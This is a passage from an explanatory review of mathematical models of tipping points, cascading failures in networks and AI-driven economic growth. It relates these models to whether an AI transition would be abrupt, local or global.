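| Upstream starts and finishes during the downstream shift | No | Yes |

The strength of the coupling largely determines whether and when the downstream system tips. In the main example, both systems tip at a pressure of 2, and the pressure on the upstream system rises from 0 to 4. The upstream system's state moves by about 3.9, and the pressure on the downstream system equals that movement multiplied by the coupling strength. The downstream system therefore tips only if the coupling is at least 2 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.51. (The units differ from those of Brummitt and colleagues.) Slightly above that level, it tips after the upstream shift is over. With somewhat stronger coupling, a fast downstream system tips and settles while the upstream system is still shifting.

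When coupling is very strong, the downstream system tips first, because the upstream system drifts a little before it tips and that drift is enough to tip the downstream one. An observer might conclude that the downstream shift caused the upstream one, although no influence runs in that direction. For instance, shares in outsourcing companies could collapse before their customers had automated much work, and the collapse might look like the start of the trouble.

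Some influences last only while the upstream system is changing. Greenland's ice, for example, adds fresh water to the Atlantic only while it melts. In such cases the pressure on the downstream system may pass its tipping point and then fall back. A fast system tips in that time, but a slow one may not. The largest excess over the tipping point that a slow system can survive is inversely proportional to the square of how long it lasts, so an excess that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as large. Hastings and colleagues similarly argue that coral reefs respond slowly enough that quick action might still rescue a reef already shifting to a different state.

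A surge of job losses during one country's transition could work in the same way. Currency and bond markets in a neighbouring country might tip within weeks, but its schools and courts would barely have begun to respond by the time the surge passed. Ritchie and colleagues studied influence in only one direction. They expect their classification to hold if feedback from the downstream system is weak, but strong feedback could produce more complicated behaviour, including oscillations.

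### Change that outruns adaptation

The tipping points described so far occur when pressure reaches a certain level. Systems can also tip because of how fast a change happens. Hastings and colleagues picture this as the landscape of hollows sliding sideways so quickly that the ball ends up in a different hollow.

Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, offer a simple model of this. A system works best under certain outside conditions, and when those conditions move, the system adjusts to catch up. Its health, x, follows

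dx/dt = −x² + 1 − (gap)²

where the gap is the distance between the actual conditions and those the system suits. While the gap is smaller than 1, the system can settle in a healthy state. If the gap stays above 1, no such state exists and the system collapses.

If conditions change at a rate r and the system closes its gap with them at a rate α, the gap settles at r/α. The system can therefore survive a steady change of any size as long as r stays below α.

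Suppose an institution closes its gap at a rate of 0.2 a year and conditions move by 10 units. If the change takes a century, r is 0.1 a year and the gap settles at 0.5, which is within the limit. If conditions reach the same end point in only ten years, r is 1 a year and the gap passes the limit after about 13 months.

In the same way, a tax office could perhaps adjust to an economy run largely by AI if it had fifty years to rewrite its rules. Vasconcelos and colleagues name AI as a likely case because, they argue, it is developing far faster than the bodies that govern it. They base this on general observation and do not measure either speed.

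They also linked many such systems into networks in which each one helps its neighbours adapt, as countries do when they share expertise. Systems with few connections tipped first because they had the least help. Their failure took support away from the better-connected systems, which then tipped too. In an example with ten systems, this cascade happened at a rate of change of 0.7, although a single system with the same average ability to adapt could keep up with any steady rate below 1. In simulations with 1,000 systems, every network collapsed completely above a critical rate. Just below that rate, some networks collapsed and others survived.

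A fast common driver could thus tip poorly connected countries before well-connected ones, the reverse of the order one would expect if AI spread outwards from the countries that lead in it. But the result depends on assuming that connections only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that connections can also transmit shocks, which might make the best-connected systems tip sooner.

### Whether economies have two stable states

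Most of the jumps in these models depend on each region having two stable states. Changing the sign of one term in the equation for a single region, to give dx/dt = −x³ − x + a, leaves only one stable state. Raising the pressure a from 0 to 0.385 then moves the economy smoothly from 0 to about 0.34, and removing the pressure returns it to 0. Linked regions of this kind would still rise and fall together, but none would jump, and no change would last once the pressure had gone.

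Economists have models with two stable states, including models of poverty traps and of booms and slumps, but these don't show that real economies would have two stable states under AI. Brummitt and colleagues describe their own model as two steps removed from reality, and they call estimating tipping points, "if they exist at all", an open challenge. Neither they nor the other modellers estimate a or s for national economies under AI.

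Both a and s would be hard to measure. The pressure a has no natural unit because it combines the price and capabilities of AI with local wages and laws. To measure s, researchers would have to separate the effect of coupling from that of a common driver. They would need a case in which the pressure changed in only one country, such as a national ban on AI, and would then have to check whether that country's trading partners changed course.

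Testing whether firms have two stable states requires the pressure to adopt AI to fall. If AI became more expensive or less available and firms kept their new methods, that would suggest two stable states, while a return to their old methods would suggest only one. So far AI has mostly become cheaper and more capable, so there have been few chances to run this test.

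## Mathematical models of failures spreading through networks

The models of linked regions treat each region as a whole. Network models instead represent individual firms, power stations or banks (the nodes) and the links between them. Researchers have used them to study whether more connection makes a system-wide cascade more or less likely. Four influential models give different answers, mostly because links represent different things in each: one firm copying another, a supply that a machine cannot run without, a transfer of excess load, or a debt.

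### Adoption that spreads by example

People and firms often copy those around them when they cannot judge a new product for themselves. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, models this behaviour. Each node in the network starts in an old state and switches permanently to a new one when the share of its neighbours that have switched reaches a threshold. A firm's neighbours might be the suppliers, customers and competitors it watches when deciding whether to adopt AI, even if they are far away.

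Suppose the threshold is 18%, the value in one of Watts's main examples. A firm with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but a firm with six needs two to switch first, because one in six is only about 17%. A change that begins at a single firm can therefore start to spread only through firms with five neighbours or fewer.

In a sparse network most firms switch easily, but the change soon runs out of firms to reach. In a dense network the change reaches many firms, but few of them respond to a single neighbour. Watts worked out where each obstacle stops a cascade. A change keeps spreading if every link it arrives by leads, on average, to more than one link it can leave by. In a large network with links placed at random, his condition gives

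onward links = (average links per node) × (share of nodes with three links or fewer)

The three is five minus the link by which the change arrives and the link by which it leaves.

| Average links per node | Onward links |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The result is above one between about 1.02 and 5.76 links per node, and in that window a single firm can set off a global cascade. For simulated networks of 1,000 nodes, Watts put the window at 1.05 to 6.14. Once the firms that respond to one neighbour have switched, better-connected firms have several neighbours that have switched, so they switch too. The cascade then usually reaches almost every firm that has a path to the others.

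The window of roughly one to six links is specific to this threshold. If 5% of neighbours were enough, firms with as many as 20 neighbours would respond to just one of them. To tell whether AI adoption falls inside the window, we would need to know both how many others a firm watches and how many of them it takes to persuade it.

Within the window, adding links eventually makes global cascades rarer but larger. Near the sparse edge, cascades come in all sizes, with many small ones and a few large ones. Near the dense edge, almost all cascades die out immediately, but any that survives spreads through nearly the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials at 6.14 links per node, and only one produced a global cascade, which spread through the whole network.

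The starting shock in that one trial looked no different from those in the other 999. A dense network can therefore seem stable for a long time and then change completely. If new AI products spread to only a few firms for years, that would be poor evidence that the next one will do the same. Statistical warning signs may not help much either. Fang and colleagues describe signals such as fluctuations that grow larger and fade more slowly, but these depend on a system moving gradually towards its tipping point and can fail when a random shock tips it.

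Watts found that global cascades are possible in more networks when firms' thresholds vary more, because some firms are then very easy to persuade and can start a cascade. In the ecological dispute, by contrast, Brook and colleagues expected varied responses to make a combined change more gradual. In Watts's model, more variation in the number of links makes global cascades possible in fewer networks, because firms with few links are easy to persuade but pass the change to few others.

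Dense networks resist cascades only while the starting group is small. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, a later extension of the model, shows that large cascades occur at any threshold if enough nodes switch at the start. Suppose every firm watches 100 others and the threshold is still 18%. If 1% of firms adopt AI, a typical firm sees one adopter and does nothing. If a price cut leads 20% of firms to adopt in the same month, a typical firm sees 20 adopters, and most of the remaining firms follow. A common driver can therefore set off a cascade in a network where no single local change would.

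### Networks that cannot work without each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two such networks, with each power station and its one paired computer relying on each other. To work, a station or computer must also belong to the largest connected group in its own network, because the model treats smaller fragments as useless.

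When some power stations fail, the computers they supply lose power. This breaks up the computer network, and the computers in small fragments stop working too. The stations that relied on those computers then fail, which breaks up the power network further. Failures pass back and forth until both networks stabilize or both collapse.

A single network with randomly placed links keeps a large working group if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the first failure, where k is the average number of links per node. For the interdependent pair, the surviving fraction must exceed 2.4554/k. (The abstract prints 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.) With an average of four links per node, the thresholds are 0.25 for the single network and about 0.61 for the pair. The equations also give the share of all nodes still working after the cascade ends.

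| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, each of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Interdependence makes little difference to small failures, but increasing the damage from 38% to 40% destroys everything that was left of both networks.

In this research, "abrupt" means that a slight increase in the initial damage makes a large difference to the outcome, however long the collapse takes. At 40% initial damage, the collapse takes about fifteen rounds of failure, which could last seconds or years depending on the system. The share of nodes still working drops from 53% to 43% between the first two rounds, then falls by about 1.5 percentage points a round, and finally falls faster until none work. An operator watching the middle rounds could easily think the worst was over.

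Hubs, the nodes with very many links, usually protect a single network against random failures, because a few hubs can hold many nodes together and a random failure rarely hits one. They offer much less protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, interdependent networks were more vulnerable when the number of links varied more from node to node.

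Complete dependence in both directions is unusual, since some power stations can run under manual control and some computers have generators. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks in which only a fraction of the nodes in each depend on the other. With strong dependence the collapse stayed abrupt, but with weak dependence the share of nodes still working shrank gradually to zero. If every node in one network depends on the other, and both have the same average number of links per node, the collapse switches from gradual to abrupt when about 21% of the nodes in the other network depend on the first in return. If both networks average fewer than 1.5 links per node, the collapse is always gradual.

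AI and electricity could cross such a boundary. The data centres that run AI need power, while a grid can work without AI as long as its operators have other ways to control it. Dependence that runs mainly in one direction favours gradual failure. If operators handed more control to AI and dismantled the older systems, the dependence would become mutual. The 21% figure applies to randomly wired networks, however, so it is not a safety limit for a real grid.

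*The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks (2012)* covers networks laid out on a grid, where each node links only to the nodes beside it, somewhat like roads or power lines. If two such networks depend on each other at all, their collapse is abrupt. A single network falls apart once about 41% of its nodes have failed, while a fully interdependent pair falls apart at about 17%. Equipment tied to a particular place may therefore be more fragile than the random networks Parshani and colleagues studied.

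Real networks also have ordinary links between them, which help nodes stay connected but aren't essential. *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks (2011)* combines these with dependency links and finds that the share of the network still working can drop suddenly and then shrink gradually to zero. Later work has refined the conditions for sudden collapse, but it still occurs in the models. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks (2020)*, a review, still contrasts the continuous breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt breakdown of interdependent ones.

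### Links that relieve overload

A network can also pass excess load to a neighbouring network. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this with a model based on piles of sand. Grains land on nodes at random, and each node can hold only a limited number. An overloaded node sheds one grain to each neighbour, which may then overload too. The grains could represent demand on a power grid, or computing jobs that a busy data centre passes to another.

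Researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each, with three links from every node to others in the same network, and varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network. As that share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would overload more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. Beyond 7.5% the chance rose again. A few links let excess load flow into the other network, which can usually absorb it, but with many links, overloads that start in the other network also spread back.

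The best level of connection for one network was not the best for both together. Adding links made the largest cascades across the whole system modestly larger, mainly because a node's capacity in this model equals its number of links. Each new link therefore let the system hold more load, which gave a large cascade more to spread. Moving existing links instead hardly enlarged these cascades. This suggests that the extra activity a connection makes possible can be more dangerous than the connection itself.

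Owners of different networks may also want different levels of connection. A network with three internal links per node did best when about 5% of its nodes had a link to a partner network with four internal links per node, while the partner did best at about 30%. Overloads from the stronger network endanger the weaker one more than the reverse. Small cascades became more common as links between the networks increased, so an owner who worried mainly about small cascades would cut every outside link, but would then face more very large ones.

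Brummitt and colleagues also tried the model on maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. Large cascades within a single grid became smaller as the researchers increased the number of links from zero to eight and then to sixteen, so the grids appeared to have fewer links than would be best. The result is suggestive at most, because the sandpile model leaves out the physical laws that govern electricity.

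### Banks that share losses

Debts between banks have a similar double effect, which depends mostly on the size of the initial loss. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) found that dense links between banks make the system more stable when the initial loss is small but spread distress when it is large.

As a simplified example, suppose ten banks can each bear a loss of 10 before failing. One bank suffers a larger loss and fails. It absorbs 10, and the banks that lent to it split the rest equally. Any lender that fails passes on its excess loss in the same way.

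| Arrangement of the ten banks | Failures after a loss of 45 | Failures after a loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, each with one lender | 4 | 10 |
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside | 1 | 5 |
| No links | 1 | 1 |

After the smaller loss, nine banks in the fully linked system split the remaining 35, and each loses less than 4. In the ring, each bank in turn takes all of the remaining loss. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise found that the ring was the most fragile arrangement when shocks were small. After the larger loss, each of the nine lenders in the fully linked system takes more than 15, and all of them fail. The number of failures in that system jumps from one to ten when the loss passes 100, the total that the ten banks can bear.

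Having no links looks best in the table only because the example leaves out the benefits of links. Banks lend to one another when cash is short, which can keep a bank from failing. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks (2020)*, a survey, describes financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile" and reports that, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, having no links would be best if large shocks were likely. It adds that the details depend on the model and on the kind of contract between banks.

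AI could cause losses that this sharing cannot handle. If automation ruined one outsourcing company, its bank might spread the loss safely. But if it ruined borrowers' businesses everywhere, every bank would take a loss at once and have no healthy partners to share it with. In the example, a loss of 15 at each of the ten banks would bring them all down however they were linked, and even with no links. The common driver would then be causing the banking cascade, and cutting the links would do little to stop it.

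### Repair, substitution and disconnection

In the basic models, nodes follow fixed rules and no one repairs them during a cascade, but people would intervene in a real one. If each of the fifteen rounds in the interdependent collapse took a day, engineers would have two weeks to restart power stations by hand, but if each took a second, they could begin repairs only after everything had stopped. The models are therefore likely to overstate how often a slow failure would spread worldwide.

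Substitution is easier to model. The independent nodes of Parshani and colleagues can represent organisations that keep a second supplier or an older method in working order. Their result is practical because backups in enough organisations change how the whole system fails, as well as protecting the organisations that keep them. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* examines protection in Watts's model, where an unprotected node always switches once enough of its neighbours have.

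Cutting links in a network can help or harm, depending on what passes through them. In the example above, separating banks into groups before a large loss arrives saves half of them. Cutting links between firms that copy one another could instead help a change spread. In a network with an average of eight links per node, a single early adopter is unlikely to set off a cascade, because a change that reaches a node can spread along only 0.34 further links on average. Halving the number of links raises that figure to 1.73, which is enough for a global cascade. When a firm has fewer neighbours, each one makes up a larger share of what it sees, so a single early adopter is more likely to persuade it.

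Three of the four models describe only breakdowns. In the sandpile model, a node can take new load as soon as it has shed the old, so even a large cascade is a temporary disruption. The models of interdependent networks and banks end in failure and do not cover what people build afterwards. Only Watts's model can describe a new way of working taking over, but the change lasts because Watts assumes that nodes never switch back, so the model cannot represent a firm that tries AI and then drops it. None of the four therefore explains why a change would persist after its trigger had gone.

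A failure cascade followed by an adoption cascade could cause lasting change. For example, losses could spread through the banks until they stop lending. Firms that rely on large staffs might then close, and competitors that use AI would take their customers. By the time the banks recovered, the old firms would be gone and new ones would copy the survivors. This change in how firms work could outlast the banking crisis.

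## Economic models of growth in one country and in the world

The models of linked regions and networks take the pressure from AI as given and follow its effects, while growth models describe where that pressure comes from. A country that produces more can buy more computers and run more AI, which helps it produce still more. If this loop is strong enough, growth speeds up by itself. Other countries may speed up too, or they may fall behind.

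### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. A country with twice the output can build twice as many factories, but it does not get twice as many workers. AI could remove that limit. Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the main lesson of research on explosive growth is that AI labour is much easier to accumulate than human labour, because a country can use its output to buy more of it.

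The simplest way to write this down is to make the growth rate proportional to output, so that it equals kY, where Y is output and k is a constant. Output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start. This is hyperbolic growth. The bottom of the fraction shrinks by the same amount each year and reaches zero after 1/(kY0) years, when output would be infinite. A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, so the formula can only describe the approach.

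If k is 0.001 and two economies start at 25 and 20, with no trade or copying between them, the larger one grows at 2.5% a year at first and the smaller one at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 36 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |

In one model, two isolated regions have the same technology and differ only in size, with starting outputs of 25 and 20. Growth accelerates in both, and the larger economy takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5. By year 39 their combined output has risen from 45 to almost 1,100, and the larger economy produces more than nine-tenths of it. The acceleration causes this divergence, because the ratio of their outputs would have stayed at 1.25 if both had grown at the same constant rate.

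### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this equation to ask whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the work speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this. He considers four objections.

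First, if countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The US produces about 25% of world output. If world output starts at 100, k is still 0.001, and the other 75% trades as one economy, that economy would grow from 75 to 750 in 12 years, while an isolated US would grow from 25 to 36. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

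He thinks the US could reach that share after developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives a share of 73%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

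No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips takes many steps in several countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate the steps done elsewhere. Davidson isn't convinced by this objection. He argues that if output fell to a third of its previous level everywhere, a US with 60% of world output would still have 60%, and it could soon make up the loss if growth was very fast. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate better terms of trade.

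His answer depends on the losses being similar. If US output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and everyone else's fell by half, from 40 to 20, the US would lose its lead. A country that relies on foreign chip-making equipment could easily suffer the larger loss.

The objection he takes most seriously is that technology spreads. A leader has to make discoveries, while followers can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew rapidly in the 20th century. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to keep out spies and hackers, stop its own companies from selling AI services abroad, and keep rivals from taking apart any chip or robot they bought. The companies would lose a lot of money, because AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. For example, American AI might teach workers in a German factory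 to build robots, which could then build more robots in Germany.

The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expect this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

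He thinks the leading AI country, either the US or China, could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. In the version he considers most likely, the US and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Such a bloc could contain far less than half of the world's people, so the change would not be global.

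The Forethought essay also considers unclaimed resources, especially those in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was already dominant could use these resources to make its lead permanent. For a country with a modest lead to become dominant this way, that lead would have to be enough to claim almost all of them.

### Whether new knowledge stays local

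Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued over a similar question in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both thought AI could bring very fast change, but they disagreed about where it would happen.

Yudkowsky expected an abrupt transition to happen inside a single project. An AI that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements. Other teams could not just buy these gains, because a change to the design of one mind might be useless in a mind built differently. He pointed to humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are built on much the same plan. A fairly small biological change gave humans control over chimpanzees, and chimpanzees had no way to trade for that change.

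Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge. No single team can produce them all, so teams gain by trading and copying. Farming and industry both spread beyond the places where they began. He expected the world economy to speed up as a whole, perhaps until it doubled within weeks or months, whereas Yudkowsky's position leads to a local jump.

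So far AI developers have found it easy to use one another's ideas. Davidson notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even the performance graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model made it easier for others to build similar systems. This supports Hanson's view, but people made those advances, and months passed between them, whereas Yudkowsky was concerned with improvements that arrive faster than anyone can copy them.

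Under the hyperbolic equation, copying prevents a widening gap only if it speeds up along with growth. Suppose a follower always has the output that the larger economy in the table had two years earlier. The leader's output is 1.1 times the follower's in year 20, 1.5 times in year 36, and 3 times in year 39, although the delay is still two years.

### Tasks that resist automation

Growth might not accelerate much even in the leading country. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that tasks that are essential but hard to improve limit an economy's growth. Economists call these tasks weak links. If AI can design a building in a minute but laying the foundations still takes a month, the building will take at least a month.

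In their model, an economy needs every task, and a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. How far it can is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is below one for weak links. When it is one half, total output is

Y = 1/(average of 1/X)

where X is the amount of each task done. Suppose people do every task at first and X is 1 throughout, so Y is also 1. AI then does an unlimited amount of half of the tasks. For these 1/X is zero, and for the rest it is still 1, so the average is 0.5 and total output only doubles. If the workers whose tasks AI took over move to the remaining tasks, X becomes 2 for those tasks, the average falls to 0.25, and output quadruples.

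| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI reaches them. If AI took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output in this model would eventually grow at a steady 2% a year, even as the economy approached full automation. Aghion and colleagues add that weak links in research can prevent explosive growth in the same way.

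Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a model of this kind to US history. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. They then simulated a future in which automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

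These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they themselves call heroic.

Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than the harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that damaging a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. So an economy that AI improves only gradually could still suffer an abrupt disruption.

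*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, also includes weak links but gives much faster growth. In the model, investment pays for computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho report that annual growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do about 50–70%. They then made investors uncertain, let AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and stopped displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three changes, the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

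The two models differ so much largely because they set the pace of automation differently. Jones and Tonetti base it on past automation, while in GATE it depends on computing power, in which the model invests vast sums. GATE's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Under its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns against reading the results as precise predictions, partly because the model assumes AI can replace people in every task without robots. Physical work is a likely bottleneck, so this assumption probably makes growth too fast.

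### Software, chips and factories

AI can help produce better AI by improving software, chip design or chip production, and each of these feedback loops takes a different amount of time. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to take over software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip design would follow, then building and running chip factories. They also estimate the chance that progress would keep accelerating once AI did the work.

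| What AI has taken over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Countries most likely to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | US |
| Software and chip design | Many months to make enough of the new chips | About 75% | US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands |
| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | A larger role for China and the Gulf states |

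The percentages are judgements that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They depend on how much extra research each improvement needs. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the research input produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that can run, so the next doubling takes only 89% as long. At 0.4 doublings, the low end of the range they give, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and progress would soon slow.

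Even accelerating progress need not be sudden. Davidson and colleagues think software could improve by a factor of about 10 trillion, or 43 doublings, before it reached physical limits. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 89% as long as the one before, all 43 would take about four and a half years, and the first six would take half of that time.

If the software loop is strong enough by itself, the US could change years before countries whose main contribution is industrial. If it isn't, progress has to wait for chips and factories, so the explosion would be slower and would tend to involve more countries. Because the loops would start at different times, regions would also begin to change at different times.

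The need to build factories and data centres also slows growth. In Epoch AI's model, each extra unit of computing power costs more the faster the world tries to expand, because suppliers of chips and equipment can't keep up. Local opposition can add to the delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after such opposition.

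### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the software loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or computing power. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per point of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

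They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. They estimate from past models that each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

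The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6. A gain of 15% a point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

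Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers they cite found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. Another estimate they cite, of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18%. The calculation therefore can't show whether the loop already sustains itself.

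There are clearer signs that the loop is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on AI coding tools in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and $600 a day in late August. But spending measures how much researchers use AI, and they could use four times as much without making four times as many discoveries.

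The acceleration might also end quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that so far AI has picked the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. Some improvements are also limited in size. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast. If training a model takes two equally costly steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves.

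AI could also become much better at research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster, while the results of managing a hospital take a long time to appear and are hard to judge. Mathematics and software might then advance very rapidly while most of the economy changed slowly, which would be an intelligence explosion without an economic transition, even in the country where it happened.

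In a 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's co-authors wrote that none of the evidence for these limits is overwhelming. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they call their own calculation very loose.

### Models with only one economy

Most of these models cannot show whether countries would change together, because they contain only one economy. GATE calculates output for the whole world, with a single planner who invests on behalf of one typical household. Growth of 23% in world output could come from every country or from just one.

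GATE's single planner also removes rivalry. The planner has no reason to hide discoveries or restrict chip exports, though such choices largely determine whether a jump stays local. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE, notes that the model works only with the planner's problem and does not treat its solution as a stand-in for what a market would do.

Jones and Tonetti's results have the opposite limitation because they cover only the US. Cunningham and colleagues say that output in their model can represent a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company, so the same equations could describe a worldwide loop or one inside a single firm. These differences are easy to miss when forecasts for different areas appear side by side. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* projects US output using growth rates from a world model, a study of 47 countries and several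 other sources, and the resulting forecasts are almost a quadrillion dollars apart by 2035.

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) examine how automation at ten or more times the present rate would affect inequality within and across countries.

Together the models suggest which assumptions lead to which kind of change.

| Assumptions | Likely result |
|---|---|
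| AI can do almost every task, and countries trade freely and copy quickly | A jump in most of the world |
| AI can do almost every task, and a bloc with over half of world output prevents copying | A jump in one part of the world |
| AI takes over software, chip design and factories years apart | Several jumps in different places |
| AI speeds up research but little other work | A jump in AI, with slower economic change |
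| Essential tasks resist automation for decades | A gradual rise |

An abrupt global transition requires that AI can automate almost every task and that the technology spreads about as fast as it improves. The growth models assume a rate of spread, and only data on adoption can show whether that assumption is right.

The models also assume that the change lasts. Jones and Tonetti assume that once a task is automated, it never returns to people. In the hyperbolic equation, setting k to zero after 36 years stops growth but leaves the two economies at 250 and 71. But if the AI stopped working, the larger economy would lose most of its workforce and could not keep producing 250.

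## Experiments with organisms, people and AI agents

The growth models assume that a change lasts, and the models of linked regions assume that tipping points exist. Experiments can check these assumptions on a small scale, because researchers can control the pressure on a system and the links within it, and can repeat the trial. Yeast populations, groups of volunteers and groups of AI agents have all tipped under controlled conditions, although the people and the agents only changed which name or letter they agreed on.

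### Yeast populations close to collapse

Yeast living on table sugar has a tipping point because its cells feed one another. Each cell breaks down the sugar before taking it in, and most of the product drifts away to other cells, so a population that becomes too sparse starves. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, diluted such populations every day. Heavier dilution brought a population closer to collapse and made its density fluctuate more widely and for longer. This is because a system near a tipping point recovers slowly from small disturbances, so the effects of one are still present when the next arrives.

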